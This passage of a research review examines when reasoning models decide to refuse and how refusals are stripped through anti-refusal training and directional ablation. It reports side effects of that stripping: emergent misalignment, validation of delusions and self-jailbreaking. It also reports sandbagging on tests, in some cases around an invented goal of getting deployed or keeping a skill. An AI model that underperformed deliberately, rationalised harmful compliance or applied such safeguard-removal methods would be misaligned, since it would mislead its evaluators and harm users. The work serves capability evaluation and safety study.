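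Ri and colleagues describe a third pattern, which they call a "refusal valley". Activations in chains that end in refusal and chains that end in compliance differ clearly at the start and end of the chain, but less in the middle. The researchers found this pattern in their four main models and five others, including one with 32 billion weights. The valley reflects how far apart the two groups are, not how strongly either leans towards refusal, so the same model can show both a valley and a plateau.

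### Whether the findings conflict

Fixing the chain of thought makes the outcome nearly certain, but this is compatible with a probe predicting most outcomes before the chain exists. Suppose that, whatever chain it generates, a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts and answers another 30, while its response to the last ten depends on the chain. A probe that classifies the first 90 correctly and does no better than chance on the rest will be right about 95% of the time. Fixing the chain would still determine the outcome for the last ten.

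The figures for GPT-OSS-20B resemble this example. Its answers to most prompts hardly varied, which fits the early prediction by Ri and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues observed a gradual decision on 32 prompts chosen because different chains led to different outcomes. Such prompts are best for studying how a chain can change an outcome, but they cannot show how often this happens.

Ri and colleagues also made the model answer as soon as they stopped its chain of thought, while Yamaguchi and colleagues let it continue thinking. A model might comply every time it is made to answer early, yet move towards refusal when allowed to finish. Only the first method would record compliance in that case, so part of the difference in timing for GPT-OSS-20B may come from the procedure.

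A real disagreement remains over how to interpret the chain.

### Whether safety deliberation is causal or decorative

Calling the chain of thought "causal" can mean that it transmits a decision to the answer or that the model forms the decision while reasoning in it. Results from fixing the chain support the first meaning in all four models, but they support the second only for the selected prompts, where different chains from the same prompt led to different outcomes. Ri and colleagues dispute that the second meaning holds in general and describe the thinking as largely "post-hoc rationalization".

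In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a reasoning model had generated any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. When they altered the activations behind this choice, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought often justified the new choice. The experiment tested tool calls, not refusals, but it shows that a model can produce plausible reasoning for a choice imposed from outside.

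*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly concludes that current models rarely consider an unsafe interpretation and then return to a safe answer. Their reasoning tends either to stay safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp", or to become harmful and remain so.

Some evidence on the other side comes from telling models not to reason. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous manuscript under review, reports results for seven reasoning models that were told to answer directly. It measures calibration as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model refuses both equally often. Only two models stopped producing a chain of thought. OpenAI's o4-mini's calibration fell from 0.45 to 0.22, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.52. The manuscript's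 interpretation is that o4-mini relies on its reasoning and that Gemini's safety behaviour is in its weights.

Four of the five models that continued to reason lost between 0.17 and 0.31, about as much as o4-mini, which makes the o4-mini result less persuasive. The instruction itself may have disturbed their judgement, and it could have done the same to o4-mini.

How a model reasons may matter more than whether it reasons at all. The manuscript sorts 2,844 reasoning chains by whether they treat the decision as difficult. Chains that weighed both sides led to the right outcome on 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless ones. Chains that assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious were right on 97% of harmless prompts but only 61% of harmful ones. This is a correlation, and prompts that draw out more deliberation may differ in other ways. A Qwen model that deliberated in 85%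 of its chains still had the worst calibration of the 17 models in the main comparison, so deliberation alone does not ensure good calibration.

The same manuscript compares R1 with a distilled model trained on its reasoning chains. Both refused 8% of harmless prompts, but R1 refused 85% of harmful ones and the distilled model only 65%, even though the distilled model wrote longer chains. R1 is about twenty times larger, so size may explain part of the gap. The gap is still consistent with Yamaguchi and colleagues' suggestion that a distilled model can learn to write what looks like deliberation without the text serving that function.

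Taken together, the experiments suggest that on most prompts, whether the model will refuse is predictable at the start of its reasoning, and the chain of thought expresses or confirms that outcome. On a minority of prompts, the content of the chain changes the outcome, and GPT-OSS-20B seems to decide more slowly on these than the distilled model does.

### What the location implies for removal

Removing refusals looks easy if the model's state at the end of the prompt largely settles whether it will refuse. Changing that state should then turn most refusals into answers, and the intervention would not need to change the reasoning that solves the problem.

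Refusal is harder to remove on prompts where GPT-OSS-20B decides gradually. Even if researchers changed its initial state, the model could return to the safety rules later and refuse. Intervening on every token would prevent this but would also affect the text in which the model works on the task. When Yamaguchi and colleagues applied directional ablation to every token, compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in models without a chain of thought, and with some loss of general ability.

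Retraining can change the initial state and the later reasoning together. Ri and colleagues came across an example while testing a method meant to make models safer. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from another source, and its compliance with harmful prompts rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, while its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. The new examples may have displaced the safety reasoning that OpenAI had trained into the model, which would mean its refusals were fairly fragile. The figures cover only refusals, so they don't show whether the retraining affected problem-solving.

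The cliff study implies that a model's compliance does not prove its safety behaviour has been completely removed, because the model can answer a harmful request while its activations still mark the request as dangerous. Its chain of thought may also discuss safety at length without influencing the answer, which limits what an evaluator can learn by reading it.

These conclusions rest mainly on small models. Activations were measured mostly in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, of which only GPT-OSS-20B is known to have been trained with deliberative alignment. A larger model might decide more requests immediately because it recognises them better, or fewer because it makes better use of a long chain of thought. Ri and colleagues note that larger models do not reliably refuse better under attack, but this does not show when they decide whether to refuse.

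The experiments also mainly measure whether a model refuses or complies. Yin and colleagues explicitly leave ambiguous answers aside, and the classifiers that Ri and colleagues used label every answer as either refusal or compliance. A model trained on safe completions may decide at the first token whether to answer, then decide much later, while it works through the problem, which details to omit. None of these experiments would detect the second decision.

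## What complete removal requires and what experiments achieved

Researchers can stop a model from refusing and still not have the version that a capability test needs. For testing, complete removal has four conditions:

1. Compliance: the model makes a full attempt at every request, including the details it used to leave out.
2. Ability: it performs as well as the original on harmless tasks that the original never refused.
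3. Deliberation: its chain of thought no longer weighs whether, or how far, to comply.
4. Disposition: its other habits, such as its honesty, effort and manner towards users, are the same as before.

Researchers often express a loss of ability in relative terms. If the original model answers a fraction *a*₀ of the harmless questions correctly and the altered model answers a fraction *a*₁ correctly, the relative loss is (*a*₀ − *a*₁)/*a*₀. For example, a fall from 70% to 56% is a loss of 14 percentage points, or a relative loss of 20%.

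The deliberation condition covers only reasoning about whether to help, so a chain of thought can mention a danger and still meet it. For example, the model can note that a solvent is flammable without considering whether to withhold the recipe.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. An altered model might answer all 100 questions on a hazardous subject, but its score in harmless mathematics might have dropped from 70% to 50%. It complies, but its score on the hazardous questions is probably too low as well. Another model might keep its mathematics score and answer every hazardous question, but consider in each chain of thought whether a detail is too sensitive to include. It meets the conditions for compliance and ability on this test, but the same deliberation could lead it to omit something when a question is more alarming.

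Conversely, a model's chain of thought might contain nothing about safety and still end in a refusal, because the outcome was fixed before the chain began. Or a model might comply, keep its ability and stop deliberating about safety, but start inventing results when it gets stuck, which would be a change of disposition. The original model meets the requirements for ability and disposition but fails the other two, because it refuses and deliberates about safety.

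### Anti-refusal training on gpt-oss

The strongest claim of success comes from OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, in which Wallace and colleagues applied anti-refusal training to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Afterwards it refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts. They also state that this training can maintain the model's ability "on benchmarks such as GPQA", a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, so this is direct evidence about a model that had learned to reason about safety rules.

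The evidence on compliance is better than the evidence on ability. The paper names one benchmark and does not tabulate scores before and after the training, so readers cannot calculate the relative loss. A loss of 2 or 3% might have gone unnoticed.

Wallace and colleagues also gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) mentions that the company had used the process for helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

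### Separating the end of refusals from new skill

The study's main results come from models that received other training in addition to anti-refusal training. For biology, Wallace and colleagues added training in the subject and in web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on hacking contests. They also reported results for a version with anti-refusal training alone, so readers can separate its effect from that of the other training.

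If the released model scores *r*, the anti-refusal version scores *a* and the fully trained version scores *d*, then *a* − *r* is the effect of removing refusals and *d* − *a* is the effect of the added training. For example, if the scores were 10%, 40% and 48%, removing refusals would account for 30 of the 38 points gained.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused, so removing refusals could not improve its scores, and browsing helped little. The added training raised scores on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error.

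This subtraction works only if the anti-refusal training did not damage the model's abilities. If ending the refusals added 30 points and the damage removed 5, the evaluator would measure a gain of 25 and could not detect the loss. The missing figures on general ability therefore matter for the biology results too.

A model that complies fully can also give poor answers because it never learned the material. OpenAI had filtered hazardous content out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had reduced the model's knowledge by comparing it with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. They gave both models the same anti-refusal training first. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have made little difference. If the models had still been refusing, the researchers could not have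 told whether a model lacked knowledge or was withholding it.

### Outside scrutiny of the gpt-oss study

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI released gpt-oss. METR (2025) describes 17 recommendations from the review. One was to provide refusal rates before and after the training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded with details of the anti-refusal training and several graphs that show the anti-refusal version on its own. METR counted this recommendation as implemented.

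METR's approval covers the study's design but not the condition of the altered model. It read a draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a retrained o4-mini, then questioned the researchers. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR reports one material edit at OpenAI's request, which removed a reference to an earlier draft, and says its conclusions did not change.

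SecureBio tested a retrained gpt-oss, which, according to OpenAI's model card, generally performed better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but worse than o3. This suggests that the retraining did not ruin the model's ability in biology. But the tested version had also received the added training, which could have made up for damage from the anti-refusal stage.

Wallace and colleagues later published the study at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Peer review gives some assurance about the reasoning, but other researchers cannot repeat the measurements on the same model because OpenAI did not release the retrained weights. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since its worst-case estimate contributed to its decision to publish the original gpt-oss weights. That estimate would have been too low if anti-refusal training had damaged the model.

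The study did not measure deliberation or disposition. The training rewarded answers that complied, so a response with a long discussion of the safety rules in its chain of thought before complying could have received as much reward as one that went straight to the task. Some safety deliberation may therefore have remained even though refusals had almost disappeared.

### Directional ablation on four smaller models

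Yamaguchi and colleagues tested two versions of directional ablation on the four models whose refusal timing they had studied. On a test set of 487 prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% with one version and 7.0% with the other. The three distilled models' refusal rates fell from between 30% and 60% to between 0.4% and about 10%.

These figures look almost as good as OpenAI's, but they rest on a lenient measure. The researchers averaged the scores of repeated answers to each prompt and counted a refusal only when the average was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt that drew some refusals and some full answers could therefore count as answered.

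The results were weaker on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the version of the intervention. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.52 with one version and 0.56 with the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues contrast these results with earlier work by Andy Arditi and others on chat models without a chain of thought, in which the same technique reliably disabled refusal with almost no loss of ability.

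GPT-OSS-20B's average scores under the two versions of the intervention are close, but one reflects a failure of ability and the other a failure of compliance. With one version, 39.9% of its outputs never finished, compared with 2.4% before the intervention. Some chains of thought looped endlessly and others turned into gibberish. The researchers scored unfinished outputs as 0, the same as refusals. The finished outputs all scored highly, averaging about 0.94, so the model had nearly stopped refusing but often could not produce an answer. With the other version, only 4.1% of outputs were unfinished, but the finished ones averaged about 0.54, so most of the shortfall came from refusals and weak answers.

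To measure general ability, the researchers gave each model three harmless tests before and after the intervention: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Scores typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms, so a model that had scored 60% before would score between 42% and 57% after.

The individual losses are uncertain because some of the tests are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. The overall pattern is more convincing because the altered model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. If the intervention had no effect and the comparisons were independent, ten or more would come out worse only about 2% of the time. These tests used only the version of the intervention that left few outputs unfinished, so the 5 to 30% range does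 not cover the version with which GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish two outputs in five.

The published examples show that some safety deliberation survived. Before the intervention, GPT-OSS-20B cited OpenAI's policy in its chain of thought and concluded that it had to refuse. Afterwards, its chain of thought in these examples no longer cited the policy but still included remarks about legality, the user's possible motives and the need for care. In one case the model decided to treat the request as fiction and complied by writing it that way. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the effect and did not count how often such passages occurred.

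### Why the two results are compatible

Anti-refusal training kept general ability intact, by OpenAI's account, while directional ablation usually reduced it. Each study left some of the conditions untested:

| Condition | Anti-refusal training (Wallace and colleagues) | Directional ablation (Yamaguchi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Refusals near 0% on unsafe prompts | Large rise, but uneven on prompts that every model had refused |
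| Ability | Maintained on "benchmarks such as GPQA", with no table of scores | Typical relative loss of 5 to 30% on three tests |
| Deliberation | Not measured | A few examples, no count |
| Disposition | Not measured | Not measured |

The results are compatible because the methods work differently. Training makes many small changes to the weights and can find a combination that ends refusals without disturbing much else. Directional ablation removes one direction everywhere and has no later step to repair what it breaks. If that direction also carries information the model uses to solve problems, the model loses part of that information too. Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret their results this way and suggest that refusal and general ability partly overlap in the activations.

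*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one distilled model with 8 billion parameters, the chain of thought can help rebuild a refusal after researchers have changed the model's activations. This may be one reason such interventions are less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

The models and resources also differed. Wallace and colleagues worked on a model about six times the size of GPT-OSS-20B, with the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues used open-weight models and modest academic computing resources. A larger model may have more capacity to keep refusal separate from other abilities, or OpenAI may have had better tools. We can't tell which explanation is right, because neither group applied both methods to the same model.

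*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) covers larger models than the ablation study did, but with a less suitable test. It applies directional ablation to six models with 8 to 32 billion weights and reports their scores on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest change was in the biggest model, Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Removing a random direction from the same model left its score almost unchanged, at 74.8%.

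This seems to conflict with the losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found, especially as both studies included Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score rose from 69.4% to 70.1%. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, it must have done worse on at least one of the three tests, since only two of the twelve comparisons showed no decline. The two teams may have removed slightly different directions, but their tests also differed. The MMLU test allowed only four tokens per answer, which left no room for a chain of thought.

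A small disturbance that has no visible effect on short answers can do serious damage to long ones. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a problem right. If it succeeds on 99.5% of steps, it solves about 78% of such problems. If an intervention lowers that rate to 99%, it solves about 61%, a relative loss of more than a fifth. A one-step test would show a loss of only half a percent. Real reasoning models can catch some of their errors, so this example exaggerates the effect, but evaluators should still measure ability on tasks that need a long chain of thought.

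Other researchers also regard retraining as the more dependable way to end refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and they report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. This supports OpenAI's result on compliance but does not show that the retrained models kept their ability or their other dispositions. Anthropic has reported both remaining refusals and changes of character in helpful-only versions of Claude.

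### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A model can comply with harmful requests while still deliberating about safety, even when nobody has tried to remove its safeguards. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine models that other developers had trained to reason, mostly with problems in mathematics, science or programming. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards they did so for 60% to 95%, although the threshold for a harmful answer was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

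Yong and Bach found that in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, the chain of thought contained an excuse that the user had not given, for example that the user might be a security professional or that the request might be hypothetical. They call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the chain of thought had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal.

The models could also still recognise harm when asked about it directly. Three of them classified 95 to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe. The test included no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. However, the result is consistent with the models' chains of thought.

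Yong and Bach looked for an explanation in the activations of one of the models, s1.1-7B. Reasoning training had made it more inclined to comply in general, and its activations represented the request as less harmful after a sentence that offered an excuse. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal at that point, refusals returned. Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data also produced a version that refused more than 95% of the requests in safety tests and maintained its reasoning performance.

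These models largely meet the compliance condition but fail the deliberation condition, because their chains of thought still contain reasoning about whether to comply, followed by a justification for going ahead. They also retain the knowledge that supports a refusal, so different wording or a little training might bring the refusals back.

The findings also suggest that removal only needs to stop the model from treating a task's danger as a reason to hold back. A model that knows enough to help with a dangerous task will usually know that the task is dangerous, and erasing that knowledge could damage the ability that the evaluator wants to measure.

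### Whether a model without safety training is a cleaner baseline

An evaluator could avoid removal altogether by testing a model that never had safety training, but such a model can also refuse.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested three base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, while the chat models built from them refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by looking for standard opening phrases, such as an apology, so they probably missed some.

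One explanation is that the pretraining data already contained replies from chatbots. Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals resembled those of a chat model. Suppressing the refusal direction found in the chat version also stopped refusals in the base version, so later training apparently strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

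That explanation fits the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, less well. Its developers had collected almost all of its data before ChatGPT appeared, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and suppressing the refusal direction did not stop them. When the researchers strengthened the direction instead, the model often responded that it did not understand the request or could not help. The model was also weak and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so some of its refusals may have reflected confusion.

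The rates depend heavily on the prompt. According to a comment under the study, the refusal rate of another base model, Pythia 12B, rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant. The model may have been continuing the text as such a character would. The three main models are also small and old, so 48% is not a reliable estimate for a current model, but it does show that refusals can appear without any safety training.

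A zero refusal rate can therefore mean that training has done more than remove the safety behaviour. If a model without safety training would refuse 10% of a set of requests, and anti-refusal training brings the rate down to 0%, the training has removed the refusals that the developer trained in and some that the model would have made anyway. It has also given the model a new disposition to comply. This may be what the evaluator wants in a capability test, since an unanswered question leaves a gap in the results whatever the reason for it. But the altered model is not the same as the original without its safety training, and its stronger tendency to comply could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

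A base model is also a poor substitute for a finished reasoning model, because it has not been trained to solve problems through a long chain of thought. A fairer baseline would have all the finished model's training except the safety data. Guan and colleagues' small model without safety data came close to this. Testing conclusively whether removal reduces capability would require three versions of one model: the finished one, one with its safety behaviour removed, and an otherwise identical one that never had safety training. If the second and third scored the same on long, difficult problems, the removal had not reduced the model's capability. Normally only the developer can run this test, because it requires a separate training run that outside researchers cannot reproduce from the released weights.

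## How removing refusals changes the rest of a model's behaviour

Removing a model's refusals may also change how it responds to harmless requests. The model may agree with users too readily, give reckless advice or put an assigned goal ahead of doing the task well. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, looked for these side effects in five existing models.

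Three of the models were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family: Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after directional ablation. The researchers tested whether these models still refused, whether they had become harmful in other ways, whether they would refuse if instructed to, and whether they described themselves consistently.

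### Refusals that remained

Most of the models complied with almost all harmful requests. The main exception was helpful-only Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes refused prompts from StrongREJECT and several other tests. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 also refused, but less often.

Anthropic had reported something similar in its system card for Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The two latest helpful-only versions often refused on a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier helpful-only versions had refused less than 10% of the time on every task in that test. Anthropic did not consider this a major problem, because the earlier versions did about as well as the latest ones on other biology tests. Still, helpful-only versions of one model made at different points in its training can differ in how much they refuse.

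OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a helpful-only version of o3-mini that the company had trained without safety data. This model still refused in some domains, though it was often easier to jailbreak there than the ordinary o3-mini. These refusals may have come from pretraining, like those of the small model that Guan and colleagues left without safety training.

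A model can also stop refusing without becoming more informative. Qwen models decline some questions on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party and answer many others from the party's point of view. In the discussion below the study, one of the researchers gave rates for both behaviours combined and for slanted answers alone. Subtracting one from the other gives the refusals:

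| Model, using a chain of thought | Refused | Gave the party's view |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| The same model after directional ablation | 0% | 96.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Directional ablation ended the refusals, but the share of answers free of the party's view fell from 6.5% to 3.5%, a drop that an evaluator counting only refusals would have missed.

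### Regret and instructions to refuse

After models answered harmful requests, Khursheed and colleagues asked them about their answers. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often produced text expressing regret and disowning the answer as inappropriate. The researchers infer from this that these models had not learned helpful-only behaviour very deeply.

Khursheed and colleagues also gave the models a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling them to refuse harmful requests. Most of the models still complied with such requests, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that had only learned to do as it is told would have refused. The researchers suggest that training may instead have broken whatever produces refusals.

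### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers often test for it with eight open-ended questions from that study. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) put each question 30 times to models from four families (two from OpenAI and two from Qwen) and found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four.

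Examples of compliance with harmful requests are also narrow data, so anti-refusal training might have a similar effect. On the eight questions, Jinx recommended dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination and occasionally invented instructions to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of these expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. It also expressed unorthodox political views more readily than the ordinary Sonnet 4. The ablated Qwen model also showed some misalignment.

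Wang and colleagues had found a milder case in GPT-4o. Their strict definition of misalignment covered only intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A helpful-only version of the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time on 44 prompts. In about half of those responses, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked about an ordinary problem in their life. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. The misalignment was limited to these few areas, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the helpful-only training.

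Further training on some harmless, ordinary human-written datasets made the helpful-only GPT-4o produce up to three times as many misaligned responses, mostly of the same types as before. The researchers did not know whether other models would react this way. If they do, an evaluator who trains a helpful-only model further in biology to raise its scores could also make it produce more misaligned responses.

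Anti-refusal training may also make a model less willing to disagree. Jinx, the ablated Qwen model and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 all supported users who expressed delusions. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model trained not to refuse can also learn not to question absurd statements.

### Sandbagging by helpful-only Opus 4.5

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test for a strategic reason. Khursheed and colleagues used a test that Meinke and colleagues designed in 2024, in which the model solves simple arithmetic problems after reading that a high score will interfere with a goal from its system prompt. Most helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5.

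In its chains of thought, the ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected its premise, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Part of the difference may therefore come from how readily each version recognises a test, rather than how honest it is. The helpful-only version may have followed its assigned goal too faithfully, and does not seem to have been protecting a goal of its own.

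Anthropic's reviews of its own capability tests found no such behaviour in helpful-only models. For Opus 4.5, another model graded 1,000 records of these tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Staff attributed every sandbagging flag they checked to grader error, apart from the refusals on the DNA test. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes a similar review of 597 records from a helpful-only version of that model and 403 from the final model. The grader flagged 20 for a closer look, all from the final model.

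The Mythos figures do not show that the helpful-only version sandbags less, because that version's records came only from biology tests and all the flagged records came from AI research tasks. The figures are also compatible with the arithmetic result, because Khursheed and colleagues gave the model a goal and a reason to underperform, which ordinary capability tests normally don't do.

### Reproducing the problems through training

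The developers of the five models have not published how they trained them, so the models' faults could have many causes. To narrow these down, Khursheed and colleagues applied a simple form of anti-refusal training to Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They included mathematics problems in the training to preserve general ability.

Many of the same faults appeared. Haiku and the Qwen models showed some misalignment, which generally grew during training. Haiku's misalignment was subtle. The model often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer. When asked, the models also very often expressed regret about their answers. They agreed too readily with users and responded poorly to instructions to refuse.

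As a control, the researchers repeated the supervised part of the training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the examples of harmful compliance. Those models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so further training alone did not cause the misalignment. The control does not show which feature of the compliance examples did, but their style appears to matter. Misalignment levels differed when the researchers used answers to the same harmful prompts from three different models.

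A reader who commented on the study reported a week-long experiment that supports the same conclusion, in which training on plain, neutral answers to harmful requests caused much less misalignment than training on answers that sounded obedient or enthusiastic. The report is informal and without published data, but it suggests that some of the harm comes from the tone of the examples and could be avoided.

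Khursheed and colleagues also tried starting from base models, which have had no safety training, but anti-refusal training often made these more misaligned than models that had already learned to refuse. Some base models refused harmful requests even after training only on harmless mathematics.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in subjects such as health and law. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. When they instead trained GPT-4o on examples of bad advice, the helpful-only and ordinary versions ended up about equally misaligned. Existing safety training may therefore limit the spread of bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

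### Side effects without training

Directional ablation changes some of a model's other tendencies, although it needs no examples of compliance and so might be expected to avoid these effects. The same reader found those tendencies largely unchanged, with some refusals remaining, but more careful measurements show the changes.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested permanent directional ablation, popularly called abliteration, on a task that never led to a refusal. Each model played a fund's research director and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. The original and ablated versions of one Google Gemma model and one Qwen model made 21,600 predictions about 60 Polish companies. The ablated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had specified this comparison in advance.

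The same kind of edit to remove refusals lowered Gemma's stated confidence by 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised Qwen's by 0.109. No version of either model predicted the market with any skill. The experiment did not test removing a different direction, so the changes in confidence may not be specific to refusal. Still, counting refusals or testing knowledge would not reveal them.

Removing refusals may also change a model's honesty. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), ablation moved scores on three general tests by at most one point but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, by 7.1 points. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* objects that simple tricks can solve two-thirds of the multiple-choice version without the question, so a lower score may reflect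 the format. According to a comment below Khursheed and colleagues' study, that article itself found that the ablated model stated popular falsehoods more readily, while a probe of its activations could still find the true answer.

In the same study of criminal law, graders found that 12.3% of the original model's summaries toned down the content, compared with 3.7% of the ablated model's. The original sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the ablated version kept. An evaluator who wants complete answers would welcome this change, even though it is also a change in disposition.

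### Training a helpful-only character

Khursheed and colleagues thought that plain anti-refusal training fails because it teaches a model to comply without giving it a consistent character. So they wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and trained two kinds of model on it. They trained the first on the anti-refusal and mathematics data, plus conversations that probed different parts of the constitution. They trained the second on the same data and on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

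Both kinds of model showed less misalignment than those with plain anti-refusal training, expressed less regret about their answers and were more likely to refuse when instructed to in a system prompt. Qwen models also gave fewer censored answers. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high. To check whether the misalignment had only become hidden, the researchers asked the models about power-seeking right after a harmful exchange. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed well below that of other helpful-only models.

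Both kinds of model still often validated delusions, despite training meant to prevent it, and misalignment was more common when they answered without a chain of thought. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else, the original models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt asking for compassion partly restored the sympathy.

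The models trained on documents also sandbagged significantly more than the ordinary models and the other helpful-only models that the researchers trained. In their chains of thought, they reasoned that completing the arithmetic would hinder their assigned goal. They occasionally reasoned this way without an assigned goal, after inventing one such as getting deployed or keeping a skill from being removed.

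The version of Haiku trained without documents often cited its constitution in its reasoning, as in "My constitution says I should be helpful." On harmful requests, its chain of thought often included instructions to comply, such as "no safety deliberation needed" or "no reason to refuse." The version trained on documents almost never mentioned the constitution and generally kept to the task.

A model that reasons that it doesn't need to deliberate about safety is still considering whether to comply. Deliberative alignment trains models to reason in a similar way, but with a rule against complying instead of one in favour. If complete removal means a chain of thought without such reasoning, the version trained on documents comes closer to it. That version also sandbagged more, so an evaluator could not choose between the two versions only by reading their reasoning about harmful requests.

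It is unclear how far these results apply to models trained with deliberative alignment, because there is no evidence that any of the models in the study were trained this way. Anthropic describes training that helped Opus 4.5 reason about the motives behind a user's request, which differs from learning to recall a written specification. A model that had memorised its developer's rules might keep citing them, or it might adopt a new constitution more easily because it already reasons from written rules. Khursheed and colleagues' experiments cannot show which would happen.

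### Whether ethical self-description runs deeper than refusal

The reader who described the week-long experiment took the regret results as a sign that refusal is a surface habit and that a model's sense of ethics lies deeper. The results offer some support for this, since anti-refusal training ended most refusals but the models still called their answers morally wrong. The models that Yong and Bach studied also identified requests as harmful and complied anyway.

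But the models may have kept expressing regret only because plain anti-refusal training never covered questions about their own answers. Once Khursheed and colleagues added the constitution and the documents, the models very rarely expressed regret and usually disclaimed feelings or ethical qualms instead. Training therefore also changed how the models described their own ethics, though not perfectly, since they sometimes still described themselves as trained to be harmless.

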